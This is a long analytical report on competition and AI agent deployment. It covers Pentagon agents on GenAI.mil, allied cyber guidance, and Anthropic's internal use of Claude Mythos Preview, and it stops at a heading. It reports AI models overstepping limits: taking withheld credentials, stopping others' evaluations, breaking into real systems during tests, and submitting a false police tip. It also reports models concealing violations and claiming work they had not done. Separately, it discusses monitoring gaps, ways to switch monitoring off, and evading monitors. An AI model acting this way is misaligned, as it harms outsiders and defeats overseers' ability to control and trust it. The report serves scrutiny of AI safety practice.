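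Officials' user counts have risen quickly but are not fully consistent. Michael said in June that 1.5 million people were using AI every day. In September, James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said 1.7 million people had used the platform and about half a million of them used it almost daily, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026). Michael's figure was therefore probably the number who had ever tried it. That same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly count higher than Mazol's all-time total. Mazol's number may have been old, since the department had given the same one in August.

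In March, GenAI.mil gained Agent Designer, a Google tool that builds an agent from a plain-language description. Staff made over 103,000 agents in under five weeks and used them in 1.1 million sessions, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks*. A session is one person using one agent once, so the average agent had run about 11 times. Popular agents can account for thousands of sessions each, so many others had probably run only once or twice. Use may have been falling, since the official who supplied the figures put the current average at about 180,000 sessions a week, while 1.1 million sessions in under five weeks is more than 220,000 a week. The CDAO later counted "hundreds of thousands" of agents in the platform's first six months.

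Many of these agents are simple because the work is simple. *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026) gives examples such as drafting award submissions, preparing notes for a meeting and turning a large project into a checklist. Other popular agents draft reports on the lessons of an operation, and a person is supposed to review each report before submitting it. An agent like this is little more than a saved set of instructions for a chatbot, and someone with five recurring forms might reasonably build five agents.

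The number of agents is therefore a poor measure of the risk. A thousand agents that each read one uploaded file are probably less dangerous than a single agent that can approve payments across the department. The published counts leave out two more useful figures: how many of the 103,000 agents connect to live systems, and how many can change records or send messages. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* advertises agents that use various data sources and that whole teams can share, so some may have much wider access than an agent that writes award submissions.

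Training lagged well behind use. By March, 1.2 million people had used Google's chatbot on GenAI.mil and uploaded more than 4 million documents, but only 26,000 people, about 2% of users, had completed AI training, according to Engadget's *Google to Provide Pentagon with Gemini-powered AI agents*. The CDAO had offered free training to all staff and the upcoming sessions were full, so the problem seems to have been a shortage of places rather than a lack of interest. Staff can draft an award submission without a course, but it is harder to recognise that an uploaded document might contain planted instructions.

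People also built agents for reasons other than military rivalry. Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, said in April that the department had lost good people through a resignation programme and that the war with Iran had added to everyone's work, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*. He described staff as "pressurized to use" the technology and said leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into GenAI.mil. Gavin Kliger, the chief data officer, told Nextgov that the growth had been "organic". The two descriptions may fit different offices, and a short-staffed team facing a deadline would want help regardless of what tools China's military had.

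### The limits that remained

The agents stayed on unclassified networks. GenAI.mil is approved for Impact Level 5, the department's highest category for sensitive unclassified data. An official told Breaking Defense that this approval comes with "clear operational boundaries". Robert Malpass, a deputy chief in the CDAO, praised a team working out how to evaluate the safety and reliability of tasks involving AI. The military version of ChatGPT keeps data inside its own environment, and OpenAI does not train its models on that data, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

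These measures should reduce leaks, but the approval mainly concerns how securely the platform handles information. It doesn't show that each agent does what its builder intended, and it seems unlikely that anyone could have tested 103,000 agents individually in five weeks. Genspark's rented computers had a similar limitation.

The restriction to unclassified networks is also temporary. Mazol said the department would put frontier models, the most capable ones, on its secret and top-secret networks too. Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, said the department was reconsidering how it integrates agents. Harper reports that Stanley also said it scared him that AI was going into everything, mainly because there wasn't enough computing power to run it all.

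None of these accounts describes a serious accident involving a GenAI.mil agent. That is mildly reassuring, although the military might not publicise one.

### What the six agencies advised

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* came out on 1 May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate led the guidance and wrote it with the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, the US government's civilian cyber security agency (CISA) and the US National Security Agency (CISA, 2026). The National Security Agency is part of Hegseth's department and specifically encouraged defence organisations to adopt the advice (NSA, 2026).

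The guidance covers five kinds of risk.

| Risk | What can go wrong | The agencies' example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its job needs | To reduce friction, an organisation lets a procurement agent into its finances, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool can then approve payments |
| Design and configuration | Builders connect parts without checking permissions or separating systems | A support agent keeps relying on an old permission check after an attacker takes over its scheduling component |
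| Behaviour | An agent pursues a goal in a way nobody intended, or deceives people | An agent told to keep a system running turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structure | Errors spread between connected agents | One agent invents an output and the others accept it as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out what caused an action | Several agents together make a wrong payment, and scattered logs hide which one made the mistake |

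The procurement agent has roughly the same access as Marta's "allow all" grant, plus the power to pay people. The behaviour category matters most for interpreting the memorandum because it includes goal misalignment. If Hegseth meant alignment in the technical sense, an agency inside his department was warning about a risk that he had told commanders to accept.

These examples are all hypothetical, and the agencies don't estimate how often such failures happen. The Vercel breach and Amazon's outage make the warning about excessive access easy to believe, but none of the cases so far does the same for the warning that agents may deceive people.

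The agencies recommend starting with low-risk tasks, widening an agent's access in stages and reducing it after failures. A person should approve any action that is costly or hard to reverse, and the people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. Until standards and testing methods mature, they say, organisations should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. Reversibility means being able to undo what an agent did, for example by restoring a deleted file. Containment matters most for mistakes that nobody can undo, such as sending personnel records to the wrong address.

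The agencies also suggest asking whether a low-value process needs to exist. According to Vincent, one proposed use of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil is filling out travel forms. Abolishing a form would save more time than having ChatGPT fill it out, and would carry no risk of prompt injection.

Hegseth's memorandum and the agencies' guidance conflict in at least two places, although their stated aims are compatible. Hegseth asked for agent development that was secure as well as rapid, and CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said his agency supports American adoption of AI, MeriTalk reports. First, the agencies advise using agents only for non-sensitive tasks, but agents on GenAI.mil may handle the department's most sensitive unclassified data. An agent that drafts award submissions is probably harmless, but one that works through medical or disciplinary records would clearly go against the advice.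 Second, a 30-day deadline makes it harder to retest when the model changes, as the agencies advise. When the two conflict, an official has a strong reason to follow Hegseth, because his memorandum is an order and the guidance is only advice.

Government policy has since moved somewhat closer to the agencies' position. On 5 June President Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI. Two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz, assess it in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen says the memo requires both speed and safeguards, with tests before deployment and monitoring afterwards. Horowitz also likes much of the text but questions whether anyone will trust this White House to implement it.

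### Whether the race extends to the office

Delay can lead to deaths in combat. Suppose one military fields a system that spots incoming drones sooner, while its opponent spends another year testing a better one. The cautious side may lose people it could have saved, even if its system would have made fewer mistakes. Formal models of a race start from the same concern.

The concern about rivals has a basis. CNAS notes that China's military has been looking to use language models throughout its command and intelligence systems. Andrew Mapes, another senior CDAO official, said the military can't take five to ten years to adopt something new, which is hard to dispute. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* summarises a debate between Harvard students in which one team argued that technological inferiority was the greatest danger and that an imperfect strategy now is better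 than a perfect one later. The other team replied that speed alone doesn't produce security, and that AI could outgrow the institutions meant to govern it.

However, the vast majority of military work is unclassified and consists largely of routine documents for personnel, logistics and contracting, a person familiar with OpenAI's military work told Quiroz-Gutierrez. Hegseth's memorandum demands the same speed for this work as for combat. His seven flagship projects include both new ways of fighting with AI and GenAI.mil, and the CDAO has to measure how fast each one deploys.

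A rough calculation suggests that a short delay might waste little staff time in an office. Michael said AI can cut the staff time for a report to Congress from 200 hours to five, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*. The department owed Congress about 1,400 reports in 2020. If AI saved that much time on every one, an eight-week wait would waste about 42,000 hours, or roughly what 20 people work in a year, in a department of about three million. Reports to Congress are only one of many office tasks, so the total would be higher, but staff waiting for a new model can usually keep using the old one. Rogelberg also notes that the quality of the AI-assisted work remains unproven.

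Some office work does affect combat. A late order for spare parts can ground an aircraft, and Glassman argues that time saved on paperwork goes to training. Staff who discover an agent's weaknesses while drafting award submissions may also be better prepared to use one for dangerous work. These are good reasons to start early, and the six agencies would probably accept most of them, since they also recommend beginning with low-risk tasks. But staff can learn an agent's weaknesses without giving it broad access or skipping tests.

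Military rivalry also makes careless access more dangerous. A foreign intelligence service has good reason to plant instructions in documents that a military AI agent will read, and it has more skill and patience than most thieves. A company whose agent leaks supplier contracts may lose money, but a similar leak at the Pentagon could give its supply records to the country it is racing against. For much of the department's paperwork, an adversary would probably gain more from a leak than from an eight-week delay.

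## Anthropic's internal use of Claude Mythos Preview

The Pentagon has waited weeks or months for models that the public could already use, but an AI developer's own staff can use a model before the public can. This internal deployment puts the newest model to work inside the organisation that trains its successors. Anthropic has described in unusual detail how it deployed Claude Mythos Preview internally in February 2026. It first held the model back for 24 hours of testing, which it had never done before, but the tests did not reveal the worst behaviour that followed.

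### Why internal use matters most

A misbehaving agent at Amazon can take a service offline, but one at an AI developer could also affect the next model. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) considers how a misaligned model might do this by deliberately doing poor safety research, hiding weaknesses in code, or corrupting the data used to train later models. It also considers whether the model might copy itself out of the company or keep an unauthorised copy running inside.

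Mythos Preview had the opportunity to attempt most of the dangerous actions on Anthropic's list. Anthropic's staff used it for research, model training, security work and the safeguards on released products, sometimes with little human involvement. It was not allowed to manage access controls, the settings for who can open what. But Anthropic conceded that it could not rely on limited permissions alone to rule out any of the listed actions.

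In August, Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). A securities filing later put Claude's share of code contributions in September at over 90%, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

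Both figures are rough measures of influence, because engineers may still decide what most of the code should do and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the 26%. Benzinga also reports that Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Even so, a company that works this way has a strong reason to give a better model the same tools and permissions as the last one as soon as it is ready.

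### The 24-hour window

Anthropic used to do roughly this. Developers save versions of a model, called snapshots, as they train it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on Mythos Preview's abilities and safety, staff could use a snapshot as soon as the company judged it ready based on tests run during training. Staff could therefore run early snapshots in coding agents, including in modes that don't require a person to approve every action. The vetting interval after training was close to zero, and each new model was given the access already in place, as expected from the third step of the argument.

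Mythos Preview improved so much during training that Anthropic added a 24-hour period in which it kept the first usable version out of internal agent tools such as Claude Code and let only a small group test it. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel.

Some of the assessments looked for bad behaviour directly. An automated audit put the model through staged situations, and the team repeated it on a version altered to suppress the model's awareness of being tested. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the company's most important cryptographic keys. The team also reviewed the model's recent behaviour in training and replayed a week of real staff requests to coding agents.

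Other assessments measured how well the model could evade safeguards and how much reasoning it could do without writing any of it down. They also checked whether it was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, on tests of dangerous abilities.

The team found no evidence that the model consistently pursued unwanted goals. It refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure, and once told the user about a malicious instruction instead of following it. But it was better than its predecessor at finishing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it had not or knowingly submitted incorrect proofs.

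The team recommended going ahead, and research leaders reviewed the findings before lifting the block. Internal use began on 24 February, the same day Anthropic published a revised safety policy. Anthropic had allowed a day for vetting, far less than the six months or more that Goldman Sachs spent building and testing its Claude agents, though it had allowed no such time for earlier models.

### What the window missed

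Anthropic later observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use. Nearly all of them, including the most severe, involved earlier versions of Mythos Preview. A researcher asked one version to stop a single evaluation, and despite warnings to be careful, it stopped similar evaluations that everyone else was running. Another version posted internal technical material on a public web page when a colleague had wanted it kept private. In several cases, an early version obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld from it.

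Early versions also tried to hide a few of their violations. Anthropic found this in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions during internal testing and found no clear case in the final version.

One of the three reasons Anthropic gives for missing the worst behaviour is that it was rare and tended to appear in very long sessions, which the automated auditor does not imitate well. Later monitoring found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's responses. A tester who read 5,000 responses would more likely than not have seen none, but a whole company using the model every day would see them fairly often.

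A small test group can't reproduce the variety of work that a whole company does. A larger group would have made the test more realistic, but it would have exposed more of the company to an untested model. Microsoft's recommendation to run OpenClaw on isolated machines involves the same compromise.

The last reason is the deadline itself, which encouraged the team to concentrate on the most blatant failures.

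Haste explains only part of the failure. A longer window would have relieved the deadline pressure and given the team more chances to see rare behaviour, but a small group would still not have been representative of the whole company. Anthropic discovered the problem by giving the model broad access and monitoring what it did. This is an uncomfortable way to learn, but it may have been the only one available at the time.

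Anthropic admitted that it did not know how risky the early versions were when it first deployed them, and wrote that such a surprise "sets a concerning precedent". It plans to repeat the window for future models, with practice runs on earlier snapshots and more tests inside the tools that staff use. Anthropic doesn't mention competitors in its account of the window, so the account isn't evidence that competition limited the window to 24 hours.

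### Clumsy shortcuts or a hidden goal

Anthropic is "fairly confident" that the incidents were misguided attempts to finish assigned tasks, and that no version was working towards a hidden goal. Consistent with this, attempts to get round restrictions were most common when the model lacked access that its task required, or when a fault stopped it from working. The attempts Anthropic detected were never subtle and often failed. This is quite unlike the behaviour of a model quietly preparing to act against the company, or of the models that have resorted to blackmail in staged experiments.

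The concealment is harder to dismiss because when Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internal activity during these episodes, they found patterns associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion. They concluded that the early versions were aware of being deceptive. A model that hides a shortcut only to finish its task still gives its supervisors a false account of what it did.

Monitoring also cannot rule out a misaligned model careful enough to do nothing suspicious, which it might keep up for months to avoid getting caught. In its April risk update, Anthropic acknowledged this possibility but thought it very unlikely for models up to Claude Opus 4.6, the model before Mythos Preview. It reasoned that earlier models would have tried something similar and visibly failed. That argument depends on each model being fairly similar to the last, and Anthropic gave it less weight for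 Mythos Preview because the jump in ability was unusually large.

Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released and also probably the one with the greatest alignment risk. It compared the model to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients on more dangerous climbs. Staff had given Mythos Preview more permissions than earlier models and checked on it less often, because it was usually reliable.

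People supervise a good assistant less closely than a bad one, and this would probably lead them to give it broad access even at a company with no competitors.

### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that maintain important software, and only for defensive security work, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Its own safety policy did not require this restriction. The decision is good evidence of restraint, since a company concerned only with competing would presumably have sold its best model to anyone willing to pay.

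In outside testing, Mythos Preview was the first leading model to complete a private simulation of a corporate network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours. The testers concluded that it could, on its own, attack at least small company networks with weak security. However, their simulations often lacked active defenders, so the model's planning ability may not have reached a dangerous level.

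The restricted release protected outsiders from misuse but did little to reduce the dangers of internal use, which continued throughout. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security effort, begun in early April, that addressed those dangers more directly. Anthropic reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and delayed most new product features.

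Anthropic cut standing access, which is the opposite of what a company in a race should do if the argument is right. But it did so only after its use of agents had outgrown its older methods of controlling access, and it says its exposure had been growing faster than its defences.

Vetting had also fallen behind in training, where Anthropic's models learn from large numbers of practice tasks. By spring the company was producing these tasks faster than it could check them. Faulty tasks can teach a model to cheat, and in February Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after noticing signs of cheating. In April it stopped all changes to its training tasks for roughly a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. A month is a long delay for a leading AI developer, but Anthropic had already trained models on some of the faulty tasks.

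### Break-ins during safety tests

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. Anthropic later found a fourth incident.

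In each test, Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access and asked it to find secret information on a fictional company's machines. A misunderstanding with the firm that built the tests had left the internet connection open, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also reported.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
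|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took data from a real company that shared a name with the fictional one, and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
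| Unreleased research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | Stopped once it concluded that they were real |

At first Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had false information about where they were. In September it partly withdrew that explanation, which had relied too heavily on the models' written reasoning, where they repeatedly called the real internet a simulation. Further experiments suggested that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been reckless about possible harm. Even the research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it usually continued when Anthropic reran the situation.

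Anthropic still found no aims beyond the assigned task and no attempt to escape oversight. The tests also ran on separate machines without access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems, so the models learned nothing about the company from them. The incidents matter for internal use mainly because the same recklessness had appeared there in a milder form, and because pre-release audits had again not shown how severe it could be.

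In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The lower rate is still high, and Anthropic is unsure how well a simulation predicts real behaviour.

### The August Risk Report and Model 2

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "very low". The April update for Mythos Preview kept that rating but added that the risk was higher than before. In June Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of a later system card, which had mistakenly given the risk as "low", though seven weeks later "low" became the official rating.

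Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic cited the recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised the rating. The August report also disclosed Model 2, an unreleased model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Staff were using both models "heavily" for coding, agent work and generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to sell.

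A developer may withhold a model from the public out of restraint, but it can also gain an advantage by using the model internally. An analyst known as ChrisGPT told Axios that if rivals slowed down while Anthropic kept going internally, Anthropic would most likely reach artificial general intelligence first. At the time, OpenAI was delaying its next model, Astra. Anthropic's explanation that such models are routine may well be true, but it doesn't address the competitive advantage, since an exploratory model that writes code all day still speeds up its developer.

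The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through all 186 pages of *Anthropic Risk Report*, was pleased that Anthropic had reviewed Model 2 before wide internal use and had tried it first in parts of the company with better controls. But the review was short, consisted mostly of discussions among key people, and drew much of its evidence from older snapshots. Mowshowitz suggested that if internal deployment poses the greatest danger, the main review should perhaps come before it.

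Anthropic relies heavily on monitoring to catch what such reviews miss. AI monitors check a large share of internal agents' activity, and researchers examine about 50 of the most worrying records each week. According to passages that Mowshowitz quotes, the monitoring has gaps that a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict, and there are simple ways to turn it off. A staff member from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, looked for further weaknesses and found several, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

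According to the report, Anthropic asked Mythos 5, Model 2 and earlier models to guess the most important weaknesses in its monitoring, and none of them mentioned the gaps or the ways to turn it off. This is rare direct evidence about the models' institutional knowledge, and it suggests they didn't know about these weaknesses, which would be among the most useful things for a misaligned model inside Anthropic to know. The result is only limited reassurance, because a model that can search the company's code and documents may not need to guess, and a misaligned one might not share what it knew.

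Some failures in the report were much more ordinary. One employee, whose AI use nobody was monitoring, gave an agent an open-ended task on machines with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that ran without permission checks, and staff noticed when it deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident. Amazon's engineer also had more access than intended, but Anthropic's agent could pass its loose permissions on to other agents.

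In another case, a label saying "internal use" switched off the bioweapon filters for outside contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this lasted eleven months. Mowshowitz says about 50,000 people were involved. Nobody seems to have decided to give these contractors unfiltered access, so the case is better evidence of poor record-keeping than of competitive pressure.

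### Doubts about the rating

Mowshowitz would have leaned toward rating the misalignment risk "medium". Anthropic said its arguments probably still supported "very low" and that it had chosen "low" because it was less certain than before. The disagreement is hard to settle because, as Mowshowitz points out, the ratings don't seem to have strict definitions.

He also asks, more damagingly, whether Anthropic would notice a misaligned model, given that it overlooked break-ins during its own tests until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. Anthropic's August post partly answers this. In it, Anthropic acknowledged that the earlier security work had neglected evaluations, especially those run by outside firms, but said that internal coding agents were already regularly monitored. It has since extended that monitoring to most other internal use of agents, and found that its new live monitors,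 which can block an action before it happens, reliably catch behaviour like that in the incidents.

A different set of new monitors, which review records afterwards, would still have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning persuaded them that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic has also repeatedly and accidentally exposed models' written reasoning to the process that rewards them in training, including in about 5% of Mythos Preview's training episodes. Researchers try to avoid this because it can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to a grader, which makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

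METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had already concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low. METR had seen some non-public material, so its objection carries more weight than most outside criticism. But the objection concerned an earlier model and a separate risk, and doesn't show that the misalignment rating was wrong. By August Anthropic itself was less confident about automated research, because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further progress.

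Mowshowitz still came away with a slightly better opinion of Anthropic. The company had volunteered many embarrassing details, and the rate of mistakes was no worse than he had expected. Other developers may have had similar incidents and said less, so Anthropic's long list of failures is not evidence that it is the most careless.

### How long disclosure takes

The public learned of Mythos Preview's internal incidents in April, six weeks after internal use began. The August Risk Report covered events only up to 15 July, and Mowshowitz thought this gap was becoming too long for such a fast-moving field. The first of the four break-ins happened in January, and Anthropic reported it in September.

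Most of that last delay was the time Anthropic took to detect the incidents. It found the January incident only in August. It identified the other three on 24 July, began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by then had noticed anything.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described more cases of the same problem, with Claude working around restrictions and submitting a sensitive form on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins. It withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During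 Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company had cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

In July, Claude sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip went to spam, so the harm was small, but an agent that can submit forms on the open internet can cause trouble for people who never agreed to test it.

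Euronews reported in October 2026 that the European Union was looking into the break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that by early December the European Commission was assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month. The companies could face fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

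Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act applies (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). Some argue that the Act's research exemption covers tests like these. The exemption might be harder to claim for a model like Mythos Preview or Model 2, which staff were both studying and using for everyday work.

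## Why AI developers say they cannot slow down alone

Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from its own staff for a day and from the public for longer, but it no longer promises to pause for as long as safety might require. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Futurism reports. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company can slow AI development without help from regulators. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies also take their rivals into account, which is some of the most direct evidence that developers feel competitive pressure. But the belief that they can't slow down alone is also convenient for companies, and it is much more plausible for a pause of years than for the week it might take to vet an agent's permissions.

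### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of risk. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For a Critical model, it requires such safeguards even during development.

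OpenAI may relax these requirements if another leading developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It can do so only for the type of ability concerned, and only if it meets four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed what the other developer did.
- It judges that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
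- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The last condition is easy to meet if the rival is careless enough. If a rival released a powerful hacking model with no monitoring, OpenAI could halve its monitoring and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk is harder to meet, though OpenAI itself judges whether it has been met.

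The clause could affect agents' access as well as public releases. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before it uses a model that reaches High for cyber security internally on a large scale, and it lists restricted permissions as one of them. In principle, a rival's carelessness could become a reason for OpenAI to give its internal agents more access.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the clause as optional. That announcement and the framework both date from 15 April 2025, so neither can show whether OpenAI has since used or changed the clause. Any open use should be easy to find, because OpenAI has to acknowledge it. But rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions less visibly, because an internal panel considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are good enough. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning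 for major deployments, but it doesn't have to announce separately that a rival's model changed the decision.

### What Anthropic used to promise

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research centre GovAI, this implied that the company would pause if it couldn't put those measures in place.

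Anthropic's promise always had an exception. At first the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, Anthropic broadened it to say that the company might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund found this exception in a footnote, and many people thought the promise was binding.

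Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the company's implied promise to pause. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It said this had not yet happened but looked likely, so it changed the policy in anticipation.

Anthropic now separates the measures it will take regardless of its rivals from those it recommends for the whole industry. It kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, but security strong enough to prevent state-backed theft of its models became a recommendation for the industry. It also introduced Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists public goals that are not hard commitments.

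An appendix contains three promises that depend on competitors.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their safety, and delay as needed to do so |
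| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Neither promise to delay applies in a close race with even one careless rival, which is when competition is thought to be most dangerous. "Highly capable" is also a demanding standard. In the July version, it means roughly that models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI has probably helped double the pace of AI progress.

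If Anthropic goes ahead with a model partly because rivals are already creating similar risks, it must publish a comparison with those rivals and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. This procedure is more demanding than OpenAI's, but it doesn't require Anthropic to stay safer than those rivals.

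Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, but none of the revisions restored the promise to pause. In April Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing even where the appendix doesn't require it, and later that month it let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows a Risk Report to leave out up to the last 30 days before publication, the kind of gap Mowshowitz complained about in August. It also limits access to fully unredacted reports to a group of at least 200 employees, whereas all staff with regular clearance could previously read them.

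### Whether dropping the promise was reasonable

Besides citing competition, Anthropic (2026) said that it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had passed a threshold, that the US government had shifted its attention towards competitiveness, and that a single company might be unable to build some of the required safeguards.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models had not passed a threshold, because passing it could have forced a damaging pause. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result. This is a good argument against rules that punish a company for measuring its own risks honestly, though any rule that could stop a company will create some of the same pressure.

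Williams and Freund initially disliked the change, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the new reporting. They pointed out that Anthropic could easily have promised minimum spending on safety, and that a company worried about collective action should be pushing harder for regulation. They eventually came to view the change more positively, because they preferred honesty about constraints to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept.

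Karnofsky goes further and doubts that such a policy would make any leading developer pause for long on its own. If he is right, Anthropic gave up little by dropping the promise.

The old policy did make a difference on a smaller scale. Karnofsky says it led Anthropic to build defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) that it wouldn't otherwise have built. Anthropic says it put the broader set of safeguards in place in May 2025 at reasonable cost, without waiting for its rivals. Karnofsky does consider it unrealistic to resist state-backed attackers within about two years, which he thinks might require a pause lasting years. Narrowing an agent's permissions is a far smaller job, and he gives no reason to think a company can't do it alone.

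### A game with two firms

A simple game shows why a firm might skip vetting even though every firm would be better off if they all vetted. Two firms share a market worth 100. If both vet or both skip vetting, they get 50 each. If only one skips, it releases its agent sooner and takes 70. But each firm that skips has a 15% chance of causing an incident that costs each firm 100, so its choice to skip costs itself and its rival an average of 15 each.

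| One firm's average result | Rival vets | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| It vets | 50 | 15 |
| It skips | 55 | 20 |

Skipping vetting earns the firm 5 more whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore skip it and earn 20 each, when they could have earned 50 each if both had vetted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A firm that promised to vet regardless would earn only 15 against a rival that skipped.

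The result depends on how much business the careful firm loses. A firm that skips vetting while its rival vets gains 20 in market share and loses only 15 in expected damage. If vetting took only a week and the careful firm lost 5 in market share, each firm would do better by vetting, even against a rival that skips it.

Karnofsky doesn't think the prisoner's dilemma fits AI today, because some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. Suppose a trailing firm's market share would be worth 10 if everyone vetted but could be worth 50 if nobody did. Even after subtracting 30 for expected damage, the firm would be left with 20, so it would prefer the race and have no reason to agree to mutual restraint. His view is somewhat at odds with the policy he led, in which Anthropic calls the situation a collective action problem.

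### Models of a longer race

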